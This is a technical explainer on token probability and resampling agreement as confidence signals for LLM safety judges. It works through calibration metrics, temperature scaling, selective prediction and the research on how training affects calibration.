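# Resampling Agreement and Token Probability as Confidence Signals for AI Safety Judgments

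## What the two confidence signals are and how they are scored

Token probability and resampling agreement are two measures of how confident a language model is in a judgment. Token probability is the probability the model gave to the verdict it wrote, which is the label or score it returned. Resampling agreement is the share of repeated runs on the same input that return the most common verdict. Companies and researchers use language models to judge whether a message is harmful, which of two answers is better, whether a reply amounts to a refusal, and whether an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) is behaving suspiciously. Some verdicts are wrong and nobody can check them all, so whoever runs the system needs a number that shows which ones are doubtful.

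Suppose a user posts "I'm going to kill him when he gets home." This could be a threat, or a complaint about a husband who forgot the shopping. A moderation model labels it "unsafe", and the operator must decide whether a person should review the message before the platform acts. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, treat this choice between trusting the model's verdict and escalating it as the one on which a moderation pipeline depends. Hu (2026) points out in *Safety-Flag* that wrongful flags silence users and overload reviewers, while misses defeat the purpose of moderation.

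### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Guard models, which are language models trained for moderation, usually answer with a fixed label. For example, Llama Guard puts "safe" or "unsafe" in its first token.

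Say the logit for "unsafe" is 2.1 and the logit for "safe" is 0.9. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, compute the probability over the label tokens alone:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{2.1}}{e^{2.1}+e^{0.9}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2.1-0.9)}} \approx 0.77$$

The middle expression is the sigmoid of the gap between the two logits, an identity that *PSRT* (2025), a paper on faster guard models, also uses. With two labels, only the gap matters, so logits of 12.1 and 10.9 would also give 0.77. This number, $p$, is the unsafe score, which runs from 0 to 1. Confidence in the verdict is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, so an unsafe score of 0.10 means a "safe" verdict with 0.90 confidence.

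*TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for local language use, uses the written token's probability under the full softmax instead of renormalising. When the verdict is "safe", it sets the unsafe score to one minus that probability, so any probability on stray tokens counts toward "unsafe". If stray tokens held 5% in the example above, the score would be 0.73 instead of 0.77. The difference is small, but a threshold tuned under one convention does not transfer exactly to the other.

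For resampling agreement, the operator submits the same message five times with the sampling temperature above zero, so that each run draws its output at random from the model's distribution. The runs return unsafe, unsafe, safe, unsafe, unsafe. The majority verdict is "unsafe" and agreement is 4/5, or 0.80. In general, for $n$ runs with verdicts $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and majority verdict $\bar r$,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(r_i=\bar r),$$

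where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Mirror-Consistency* (2024) describes this as the most common confidence score built from repeated samples. The other name for it, self-consistency, comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), where the aim was better answers: sample many lines of reasoning and keep the majority conclusion. The use of the vote share as a confidence score came on top of that.

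Agreement is coarse, since five runs of a two-way verdict can only produce 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. It also has a floor that depends on the number of options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) notes that a model choosing at random among four options still agrees with itself about a quarter of the time. Ding therefore treats agreement as a score that needs checking and does not assume that 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes repeated runs as a Monte Carlo estimate (an estimate by random draws) of the model's answer distribution, which is why the agreement of 0.80 in the example is close to the token probability of 0.77. The two figures can diverge when the model reasons before it answers.

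Bootstrap agreement also counts votes, but each vote comes from a judge that has seen different examples. The name comes from statistics, where a bootstrap redraws a dataset from itself many times to see how much a result depends on the particular data. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) introduced a version for language-model judges called Simulated Annotators. In the *SCOPE* setup (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), one model judges each item five times, each time after reading five worked examples drawn from a pool of 50, and the confidence is the majority's share of the five votes. With trained classifiers, the equivalent is to train several copies on different resamples of the training data. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes data uncertainty from model uncertainty. Data uncertainty arises because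 human raters disagree about a comment, and more training data will not remove it. Model uncertainty comes from gaps in training, such as slang the classifier never saw. A single classifier's probability expresses data uncertainty. Resampling is worth the extra work because differences between classifiers trained on different data can reveal model uncertainty.

Verbalized confidence is a figure the model writes in its own text. Hu's prompt asks for a number from 1 to 10 along with the verdict, and Bachar and colleagues ask for one from 0 to 100. This requires neither access to logits nor repeated runs. *ConfTuner* (2025), a method for training models to write better confidence figures, makes explicit that the model has a probability for each of the tokens 0 to 100 after the prefix "Confidence:", and the reader sees only the token it outputs. A model can therefore write "90" when "60" was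 nearly as probable.

### Stating a probability and sorting the errors

An operator can ask two different things of any of these numbers. One is that it be a correct probability. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $\hat Y$ is the verdict, $Y$ the truth and $\hat P$ the confidence. Of 100 verdicts held at 0.8, 80 should be right. The other is ranking: likely errors should sit at the bottom of the list when someone sorts the verdicts by confidence.

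A confidence signal can rank verdicts well without being calibrated, or the reverse. A moderator that gives 0.99 to every correct verdict and 0.98 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly, but if a third of its verdicts are wrong, its probabilities are far too high. A moderator that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 on every item is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer decide which verdicts to check first.

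Four scores recur in the literature, and all of them can be computed from a toy set of ten verdicts. The table lists the verdicts from most to least confident. For each verdict, the fourth column gives the error rate among that verdict and all those above it. The last column is used in the discussion of temperature scaling below.

| Rank | Confidence | Verdict correct? | Error rate down to this rank | Confidence at T = 3 |
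|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | yes | 0/1 = 0.00 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.98 | yes | 0/2 = 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.97 | no | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.96 | yes | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.95 | yes | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.88 | yes | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.86 | yes | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.84 | no | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.68 | no | 3/9 = 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.64 | yes | 3/10 = 0.30 | 0.55 |

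**Expected calibration error (ECE).** Nobody can measure accuracy at exactly $p = 0.97$ from one verdict, so Guo and colleagues group verdicts into bins of similar confidence. ECE is the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the bin's share of the $n$ verdicts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

With bins 0.1 wide, the five most confident verdicts share a bin, with mean confidence 0.97 and accuracy 4/5, a gap of 0.17. The next three have mean confidence 0.86 and accuracy 2/3, a gap of 0.193. The last two have mean confidence 0.66 and accuracy 1/2, a gap of 0.16. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the verdicts gives ECE = 0.5 × 0.17 + 0.3 × 0.193 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.175. Confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, so the verdicts are overconfident. The ECE depends on where the bin edges fall, and it is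 noisy with so few verdicts per bin.

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Here it is 0.228, mostly because of the errors made with confidence 0.97 and 0.84. It requires no bins, but its drawback for this purpose is that it combines calibration with ranking, so a change in the score does not show which one changed.

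**AUROC** is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong verdict in which the correct verdict has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Here there are 7 × 3 = 21 pairs, and the correct verdict has the higher confidence in 14 of them, so AUROC is 0.67. A signal that ranks at random scores 0.5. Papers on moderation also use "AUROC" for how well the unsafe score separates harmful from harmless content. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) uses it in this second sense. Kivlichan and colleagues use the first sense and call it Calibration AUROC, although it measures ranking. In either sense a constant prediction scores 0.5, and Weng and colleagues warn that it can still have a low ECE if the constant is close to the observed rate.

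**AURC** is the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is in the fourth column of the table. Coverage is the fraction of verdicts the system accepts, starting from the most confident, and selective risk is the error rate among them. If the operator accepts the top seven verdicts and sends three to a person, coverage is 0.7 and selective risk is 1/7, or 14%, compared with 30% for accepting all ten. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that AURC equals the average of the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages. The ten values in the table average 0.198. If the three errors had the lowest confidence, the average would be 0.065, and if the order were random, the expected average would be 0.30.

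Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC weights high-confidence errors too heavily. In the toy set, for example, the single error at rank 3 accounts for 0.143 of the total 0.198. They propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all items before averaging, which makes an error's weight fall evenly with its rank. AURC also improves with accuracy, not just with better ranking. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, if two systems have the same accuracy, one has the better ROC curve throughout (the curve whose area is AUROC) exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve throughout. This equivalence no longer holds when accuracies differ. That matters for comparing resampling agreement with token probability, because a majority of five runs sometimes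 gives a different verdict from a single run, and the two signals are then evaluated on different sets of errors.

### Temperature scaling

The usual way to correct overconfidence is to divide every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax. A $T$ above 1 moves the probabilities toward even odds, and a $T$ below 1 moves them toward certainty. Guo and colleagues brought the method into neural-network calibration, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea back to a 1958 statistical test by Cox. The developer chooses the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the true label, on a fresh set of items with known labels. One number is hard to overfit, but Mattei and Loureiro describe a case where the method fails. If the model makes no errors on a small calibration set, the best $T$ by this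 measure is zero, which turns every verdict into a certainty. Developers who can see only the probabilities, and not the logits, can get the same result by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and renormalising.

For the toy set, $T = 3$ (picked by hand) lowers mean confidence from 0.875 to 0.69, close to the accuracy of 0.70, and reduces ECE from 0.175 to about 0.04. The order of the rows does not change, because confidence in a two-way verdict is the sigmoid of the larger logit minus the smaller, and dividing all these gaps by the same positive number preserves their order. AUROC therefore stays at 0.67 and AURC at 0.198, and the error at rank 3 keeps its rank but has lower confidence.

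With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how items rank by confidence, though it never changes an item's predicted label. For example, a verdict with label probabilities 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24 is at first more confident than one with 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, but at $T = 3$ their top probabilities become 0.39 and 0.44. Platt scaling, an older method that fits an offset as well as a scale, can change even two-way verdicts because the offset moves the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe".

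Temperature scaling works poorly on agreement shares. Five votes out of five is a probability of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1, so no temperature can lower the confidence of a unanimous verdict. A simple alternative is histogram binning, which Guo and colleagues also describe. It replaces the probability of 1 with the fraction of unanimous verdicts that were right on labelled data, but it gives every unanimous verdict the same confidence.

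"Temperature" here refers to both sampling temperature and temperature scaling, which use the same arithmetic at different points. Sampling temperature is applied before the model draws its output and changes how often repeated runs agree, while temperature scaling happens afterwards and changes only the reported confidence.

### Selective prediction

Selective prediction means accepting verdicts above a confidence threshold and sending the rest to a person or a stronger model. The idea is older than language models. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) developed it for neural networks, using a rule that rejects enough items to keep the error rate below a limit set by the user. Safety work relies on selective prediction because people have limited time for review, and because a threat that the model confidently judged safe is accepted without anyone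 checking it.

The way the operator sets the threshold determines whether the signal must be calibrated or only needs to rank comments correctly. Kivlichan and colleagues consider reviewers who can read a fixed fraction of comments. The system sends them the least certain ones, so halving every confidence figure would not change which comments they read. Bachar and colleagues set the threshold by weighing how bad a missed error is against how bad a review is. If a missed error is ten times as bad, a person should review any message with more than a 1 in 10 chance of error, including the message about the husband, which has a confidence of 0.77. This rule treats the confidence figure as the actual probability of being correct, so the figure must be calibrated. An overconfident model would skip some messages that should be reviewed, even if it ranked them perfectly.

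Real policies often use more than one threshold. The guard in *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a classifier for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when its unsafe score is at least 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt to review if the most likely label has a probability of at most 0.55, and allows it if not. Because the refusal threshold is below 0.5, the guard will refuse some prompts that it rates as more likely acceptable than not.

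A threshold that kept errors under 10% on last month's data may not do so on new data, because a small sample can have a low error rate by chance. Badshah and colleagues correct for this using a labelled calibration set. Each accepted error counts $1-\alpha$ and each accepted correct verdict counts $-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerated error rate, and the procedure picks the loosest threshold at which the total is $-1$ or less. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and no errors, a threshold must accept at least ten calibration verdicts to meet this condition. The guarantee covers the average error rate among accepted verdicts. It assumes that the calibration items and later ones are exchangeable, like cards from one shuffled deck. This assumption fails under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those used for calibration.

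## When the two signals measure the same thing and when they differ

Agreement (0.80) and token probability (0.77) nearly matched for the message about the husband. How closely they should match depends mainly on whether the judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

### One-token verdicts

Suppose a judge answers with a single token, writes nothing before it, and gives "unsafe" the probability $p$ and "safe" the probability $1-p$. At a sampling temperature of 1, the software draws the verdict from these probabilities unchanged, so each run is a toss of a coin that lands on "unsafe" with probability $p$. If the runs are independent, the number $K$ of "unsafe" votes in $k$ runs follows the binomial distribution:

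$$P(K=j)=\binom{k}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}$$

One vote, coded as 1 or 0, has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. The variances of independent votes add up to $kp(1-p)$, and dividing the count by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$. The vote share $K/k$ therefore has mean $p$ and standard error

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{k}}.$$

When the probability $p$ of an "unsafe" verdict is 0.9, the standard error of the agreement rate is 0.13 with five runs and 0.03 with a hundred. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. Five runs also rank items poorly when $p$ is close to 1. All five return "unsafe" 59% of the time when $p$ is 0.90 and 95% of the time when $p$ is 0.99, so many items with quite different probabilities tie for the highest score.

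Resampling this kind of judge uses extra runs to estimate a probability that the first run already computed. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, call a sampled yes/no verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the token probability. They use the probability as their baseline because a single yes or no leaves most items tied.

The relation depends partly on whether the runs are independent. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) mentions caching and shared randomness as ways independence can fail. If a server stores the first reply and returns it four more times, the operator sees perfect agreement but learns nothing from the extra runs.

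Several tokens can also express the same verdict, for example "unsafe" with and without a capital letter. Gulati and Wunder add up the probabilities of all tokens that express "yes", do the same for "no", and divide each sum by their combined total. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this to answers of any length in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They define the probability of an answer as the total probability of every string with that meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. Nobody can list all such strings, so they estimate the total by sampling at temperature 1 and grouping the outputs by meaning.

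### How settings and small samples distort agreement

Many systems sample at a temperature below 1, which makes the judge look more consistent than its probabilities imply. A probability of 0.90 corresponds to a logit gap of $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. Sampling at temperature 0.7 divides the gap by 0.7, which gives 3.14, and the sigmoid of 3.14 is 0.96. Even with unlimited runs, the operator would measure agreement of 0.96, not 0.90. At temperature 0 the judge always returns its more probable label, so agreement is 1 even if the probability is 0.51.

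An operator who knows the sampling temperature can correct for it in one-token verdicts by multiplying the log-odds of the measured share by that temperature, here 0.7. This doesn't work for unanimous votes, because their log-odds are infinite. Hu reports agreement over five generations per item but doesn't state the sampling temperature, so readers can't convert those shares into probabilities.

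A setting called top-p can have a more drastic effect because it restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. If "safe" has probability 0.95 and top-p is 0.9, the software discards "unsafe" before drawing, and every run returns "safe".

Agreement is also biased upward, because the operator counts the votes first and then reports the share of whichever label won. Take a judge with $p = 0.5$, which has no preference at all. Five runs split 3–2 with probability 20/32, 4–1 with probability 10/32 and 5–0 with probability 2/32. The average majority share is

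$$0.6\times\tfrac{20}{32}+0.8\times\tfrac{10}{32}+1.0\times\tfrac{2}{32}\approx 0.69.$$

The bias shrinks quickly as $p$ moves away from 0.5. Average agreement over five runs is 0.75 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.90 at $p = 0.9$. The bias is therefore largest on the borderline items that most need review. Nowak proves the general result by showing that the measured minority share is too low on average. For an even number of runs $n$, the bias is at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, or about 0.04 at a hundred runs.

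Testing more items doesn't remove this bias from a dataset-wide measure of a judge's consistency. Nowak derives a bound on the total squared error and finds how to divide a fixed number of calls between prompts and repeats to minimise it. With 10,000 calls, the best split is about 63 prompts with 160 calls each, far more repetition than the five runs common in practice. For a single item, a simpler remedy is to report the share of "unsafe" votes whichever label wins, because that share is unbiased at temperature 1.

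Rare verdicts cause a separate problem. If a judge would flag an item with probability $q$, then $k$ runs produce no flags with probability $(1-q)^k$. The largest $q$ that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

$$(1-q)^k = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{k} \approx \frac{3}{k},$$

where the approximation uses $\ln(1-q)\approx -q$ for small $q$. A hundred runs without a flag show only that the flag rate is probably below 3%, and a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs. At five runs the approximation is poor, and the exact bound is 0.45. Five "safe" verdicts in a row are thus compatible with a judge that would flag the item almost half the time. A single reading of the token probability can distinguish 0.001 from 0.1.

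Token probabilities also have a cut-off when an API returns only the most probable tokens. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the API for GPT-4o listed five tokens per position, and the researchers assigned a probability of 0 to any answer option missing from the list. They expected little effect on their averages because the missing options were the least likely. But in a two-way safety verdict, if "unsafe" is missing from the list, the same rule turns a very probable "safe" into a certain one and erases small differences in probability that could help find rare threats.

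### Twenty samples in place of a hidden probability

Researchers have used the binomial relation in reverse, drawing samples because they could not see the probability. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, had language models grade summaries and dialogue replies, for instance on a scale from 1 to 5. Plain grades were a blunt measure. One digit often dominated, and the models usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many texts tied. G-Eval instead averages the possible grades $s_i$, weighted by their probabilities:

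$$\text{score}=\sum_i p(s_i)\,s_i$$

GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 grades per text at temperature 1 and used the frequencies as estimates of $p(s_i)$. They set top-p to 1 so that no grade was cut off. They requested only scores, with no reasoning about the particular text before the grade, so the binomial formula applies. Each estimated probability has a standard error of up to 0.11, and a grade with a true probability of 2% is absent from two out of three sets of 20. On a benchmark of news summaries, the weighted score still matched human ratings slightly better than the plain grade did, with an average rank correlation of 0.514 compared with 0.502.

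*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses the same idea with eight scores per response and describes their mean as a Monte Carlo estimate of the expected score. The original reason for sampling also still applies. Hu could read token probabilities from OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini but not from gpt-5.4-mini, a reasoning model whose API doesn't return them.

### Verdicts that follow written reasoning

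Now let the judge write some reasoning $z$ before its verdict $y$ on the input $x$. The reasoning differs from run to run, and the verdict token depends on it. The probability that a fresh run ends in "unsafe" is an average over all the reasoning the judge might write:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z)$$

A token probability read at the end of one run is $P(y\mid x,z)$, where $z$ is the reasoning the judge wrote in that run. Agreement across runs estimates $P(y\mid x)$, because each run draws new reasoning as well as a new verdict. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) likewise describes majority voting as averaging over the reasoning, which it treats as a hidden variable. The paper also states that it used voting because token probabilities were unavailable for the closed models it tested.

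Suppose that on the message about the husband, 30% of reasoning traces (the texts written before the verdict) conclude that it is a threat and end with $P(\text{unsafe}) = 0.99$. The other 70% conclude that it is a complaint and end with 0.01. Then

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=0.3\times 0.99+0.7\times 0.01=0.304,$$

but a single reading gives 0.99 or 0.01 and never anything near 0.304. In three runs out of ten, the operator sees an "unsafe" verdict with almost complete confidence, although most fresh runs would contradict it. Temperature scaling does not solve this. It could soften 0.99 and 0.01, but the reading would still depend on which trace came up.

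Real judges can be this extreme. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), the verdict token after written reasoning had a median probability of 1.000 over 279 responses. This fits the explanation in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) that the judge loses its initial uncertainty by committing to one reasoning trace.

An operator who has token probabilities and can afford several runs has two ways to estimate the average. One is to count the votes. The other is to read the token probability at the end of each trace, $q_i = P(\text{unsafe}\mid x,z_i)$, and take the mean of these readings. Both estimates are correct on average, provided that the traces and verdicts come from sampling at temperature 1. Their variances differ. Writing $\mu$ for the true average, the law of total variance splits the variance of one vote into two parts:

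$$\underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{one vote}}=\underbrace{\text{Var}(q)}_{\text{differences between traces}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{the final draw of the verdict}}$$

Averaging the probabilities leaves only the variance between traces, because the operator uses each probability directly instead of drawing a verdict at random. Random draws can add variance but cannot reduce it, so averaging never has a higher variance than voting with the same number of runs. How much averaging helps depends on how close each trace's final probability is to 0 or 1.

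| Judge | Average $P(\text{unsafe})$ | Variance of one vote | Variance of one reading | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of traces end at 0.99, 70% at 0.01 | 0.304 | 0.212 | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| 30% of traces end at 0.7, 70% at 0.3 | 0.420 | 0.244 | 0.034 | 7.25 |
| No reasoning, $p = 0.9$ | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0 | unlimited |

When a judge's reasoning always ends in near-certainty, nearly all the randomness comes from which reasoning trace is sampled, and averaging the token probabilities gains only about 5% over counting votes. When the traces end at 0.7 and 0.3, the mean of five probability readings is as precise as a vote over 36 runs. Customers of a provider that hides token probabilities therefore lose very little with the first kind of judge but a good deal with the second. If the judge answers without reasoning first, a single reading gives its exact probability.

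A lower sampling temperature is also harder to correct for when the judge reasons before giving a verdict, because it affects the sampling of every token in the trace and therefore how often the judge reaches each conclusion. For a one-token verdict, multiplying the log-odds by the temperature recovers $p$, but no such formula recovers $P(y\mid x)$ from votes on traces sampled at 0.7. An operator whose judge reasons at 0.7 in production can still use the vote share to describe that system, as long as the calibration runs used the same settings.

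### What bootstrap agreement adds

Bootstrap agreement varies the judge's training data or worked examples instead of its random draws, similar to how ensembles of reward models combine separately trained copies. It can be higher or lower than the token probability.

A judge might be run with five different sets of examples, returning its more probable label each time. If its probabilities of "unsafe" are 0.55, 0.60, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.65, all five votes are "unsafe" and bootstrap agreement is 1.0, although the average probability is only 0.58. The judge's confidence is low, but its verdict doesn't depend on the examples. If the probabilities are 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.05, agreement falls to 0.6, although the judge has 95% confidence in its verdict each time. An operator with a single prompt can't detect this dependence on the examples by rerunning the prompt, since every run contains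 the same examples.

The votes in a bootstrap are less independent than they look. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that even different language-model judges often share pretraining text, architecture and prompt templates, so their errors are correlated. The paper proves that a weighted majority vote, which is optimal when judges err independently given the true label, can be suboptimal when they don't. The voters in a bootstrap are copies of one model given different examples, so they also share all their weights, and the problem should be at least as severe for them.

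### Errors that every run shares

No amount of repetition reveals a mistake that the judge makes every time. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, make this exact for the vote share $\hat p$ of a given answer. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then the expected squared error over $n$ runs is

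$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-c)^2\big]=\underbrace{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{(p-c)^2}_{\text{model error}}.$$

If the judge returns "unsafe" with probability 0.9 and the correct label is "safe", the model error is 0.81. Going from five runs to a hundred lowers the estimation error from 0.018 to 0.0009 but does not change the model error. Reading the token probability of a one-token verdict removes the estimation error, but the model error is still 0.81. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) points out that repeated samples from one model repeat its systematic mistakes, which then win a majority vote.

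Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how serious this is for factual questions. They took each model's answer at temperature 0, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning. They then tested how well several signals separated these errors from correct answers, using four models and two question sets:

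| Signal | AUROC, self-consistent errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings) | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations, same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy's failure follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. Every self-consistent error has minimal spread, so it scores as confident as the most consistent correct answers and more confident than correct answers that vary. The low scores for token probability are more informative, because the selection did not guarantee them. They suggest that an operator cannot catch a unanimous wrong verdict by switching from one signal to the other. The questions had factual answers, and safety verdicts may behave differently,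 but the algebra above applies to both.

In Tan and colleagues' tests, larger models made far fewer errors of other kinds but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. Checking an answer with a different model is more useful than running the same model again. Llama3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's activations to the trained classifier raised its AUROC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. That classifier learns from labelled answers, which provide information that neither resampling nor token probability contains.

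### One name for several measurements

Comparing agreement with token probability requires checking what each paper computed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) reviews twelve studies that compare verbalized confidence with a probability-based signal. In one of them, by Tian and colleagues (2023), "label probability" is the frequency of an answer in ten samples, which is resampling agreement. Other studies use P(True), the probability of the token "True" when the model judges its own proposed answer, or inverse perplexity, the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in a response. If the response includes reasoning, inverse perplexity depends heavily on how predictable the wording is, and it can be high even when the next run would reverse the verdict.

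The term "bootstrap" is just as ambiguous. Hu resamples the test items 2,000 times to compute error bars for the benchmark score, using only one judge per item.

Even two studies that both use token probability may measure different things. Kim and Kang took answers that five open models had already given to questions from four datasets and computed the probability of the same answer tokens after different prompts, keeping the answers, their correctness labels and the verbalized confidence fixed. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, and average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Verbalized confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 throughout, which was higher than that of token probability after the first prompt and lower after the second. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset,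 the prompt changed which signal had the higher AUROC, by more than sampling noise could explain.

Most of the change came from the instruction. Asking for only a short answer, with no mention of confidence, was enough to remove verbalized confidence's average advantage in AUROC. Safety judges usually choose from fixed labels, so Kim and Kang's multiple-choice test is the closest comparison. In that test, the prompts already asked for a single letter, AUROC moved by only 0.043 on average, and the signal with the higher AUROC never changed. Calibration was less stable. Changing the prompt moved the gap in ECE between the two signals by at most 0.057 for four of the models, but for Qwen3.5-9B by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other.

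## Question answering: how training changes what agreement means

How developers train a model strongly affects whether giving the same answer on 80% of runs means it is right 80% of the time. Question answering is a good way to study this because researchers can check each answer against a known one, whereas people often disagree about whether a message is a threat. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, behaves quite differently in this respect from the assistant developers later train from it.

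### Why predicting text should calibrate agreement

Nakkiran and colleagues call a model semantically calibrated when the rate at which its sampled answers agree in meaning, even if worded differently, matches its accuracy. Developers don't train models for this; pretraining only trains them to give high probability to the next token of real text.

The explanation they propose is that miscalibration would leave an easy improvement unused. Suppose that where 70% of a model's answers agree, the common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could multiply the probability of every string expressing that answer by 0.64 and renormalise, which moves 70% to 60%. Its loss, the negative log-likelihood of the true text, would fall by

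$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3}\approx 0.023$$

per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result: a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment based on its agreement level can lower its loss.

The rest of the argument is less secure. It depends on the assumption that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The model must start shifting probability at the first token, so this improvement is easy only if the model can predict from the question alone how likely it is to reach its most common answer. It doesn't need to identify the correct answer. The model can plausibly make this prediction for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long maths problem, where it finds its answer by working through the steps.

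Three predictions follow. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Instruction tuning by reinforcement learning can break this calibration, because a reward replaces the loss that the argument depends on. Written reasoning can also break it, even in a base model, because the answer depends on reasoning the model hasn't yet written.

### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

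Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses were fairly well calibrated. Both were trained with the ordinary next-token loss. The third version was also trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, and it was significantly miscalibrated. These results cover only one family of models, but they suggest that the type of loss affects calibration more than learning to follow instructions does.

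Less expectedly, reasoning made base models underconfident on maths problems. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up well under 100% of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on grade-school problems, but they were overconfident on competition-level ones.

The researchers tested the mechanism by training small add-on modules for five base models. Each module was trained to produce the full model's spread of answers directly from the question. Models whose modules closely matched that spread were also well calibrated. The modules did worst on models that reasoned and on the smallest model when it answered in sentences. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an operator could run it on unlabelled messages.

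Guard models fine-tuned on "safe" and "unsafe" labels are often trained with the next-token loss too, so the theory gives some reason to expect them to be calibrated on inputs like their training data. But Nakkiran and colleagues also note that developers of classifiers often keep training after the loss on held-out data starts to rise, because they use accuracy to decide when to stop. A guard model trained that way could easily be overconfident.

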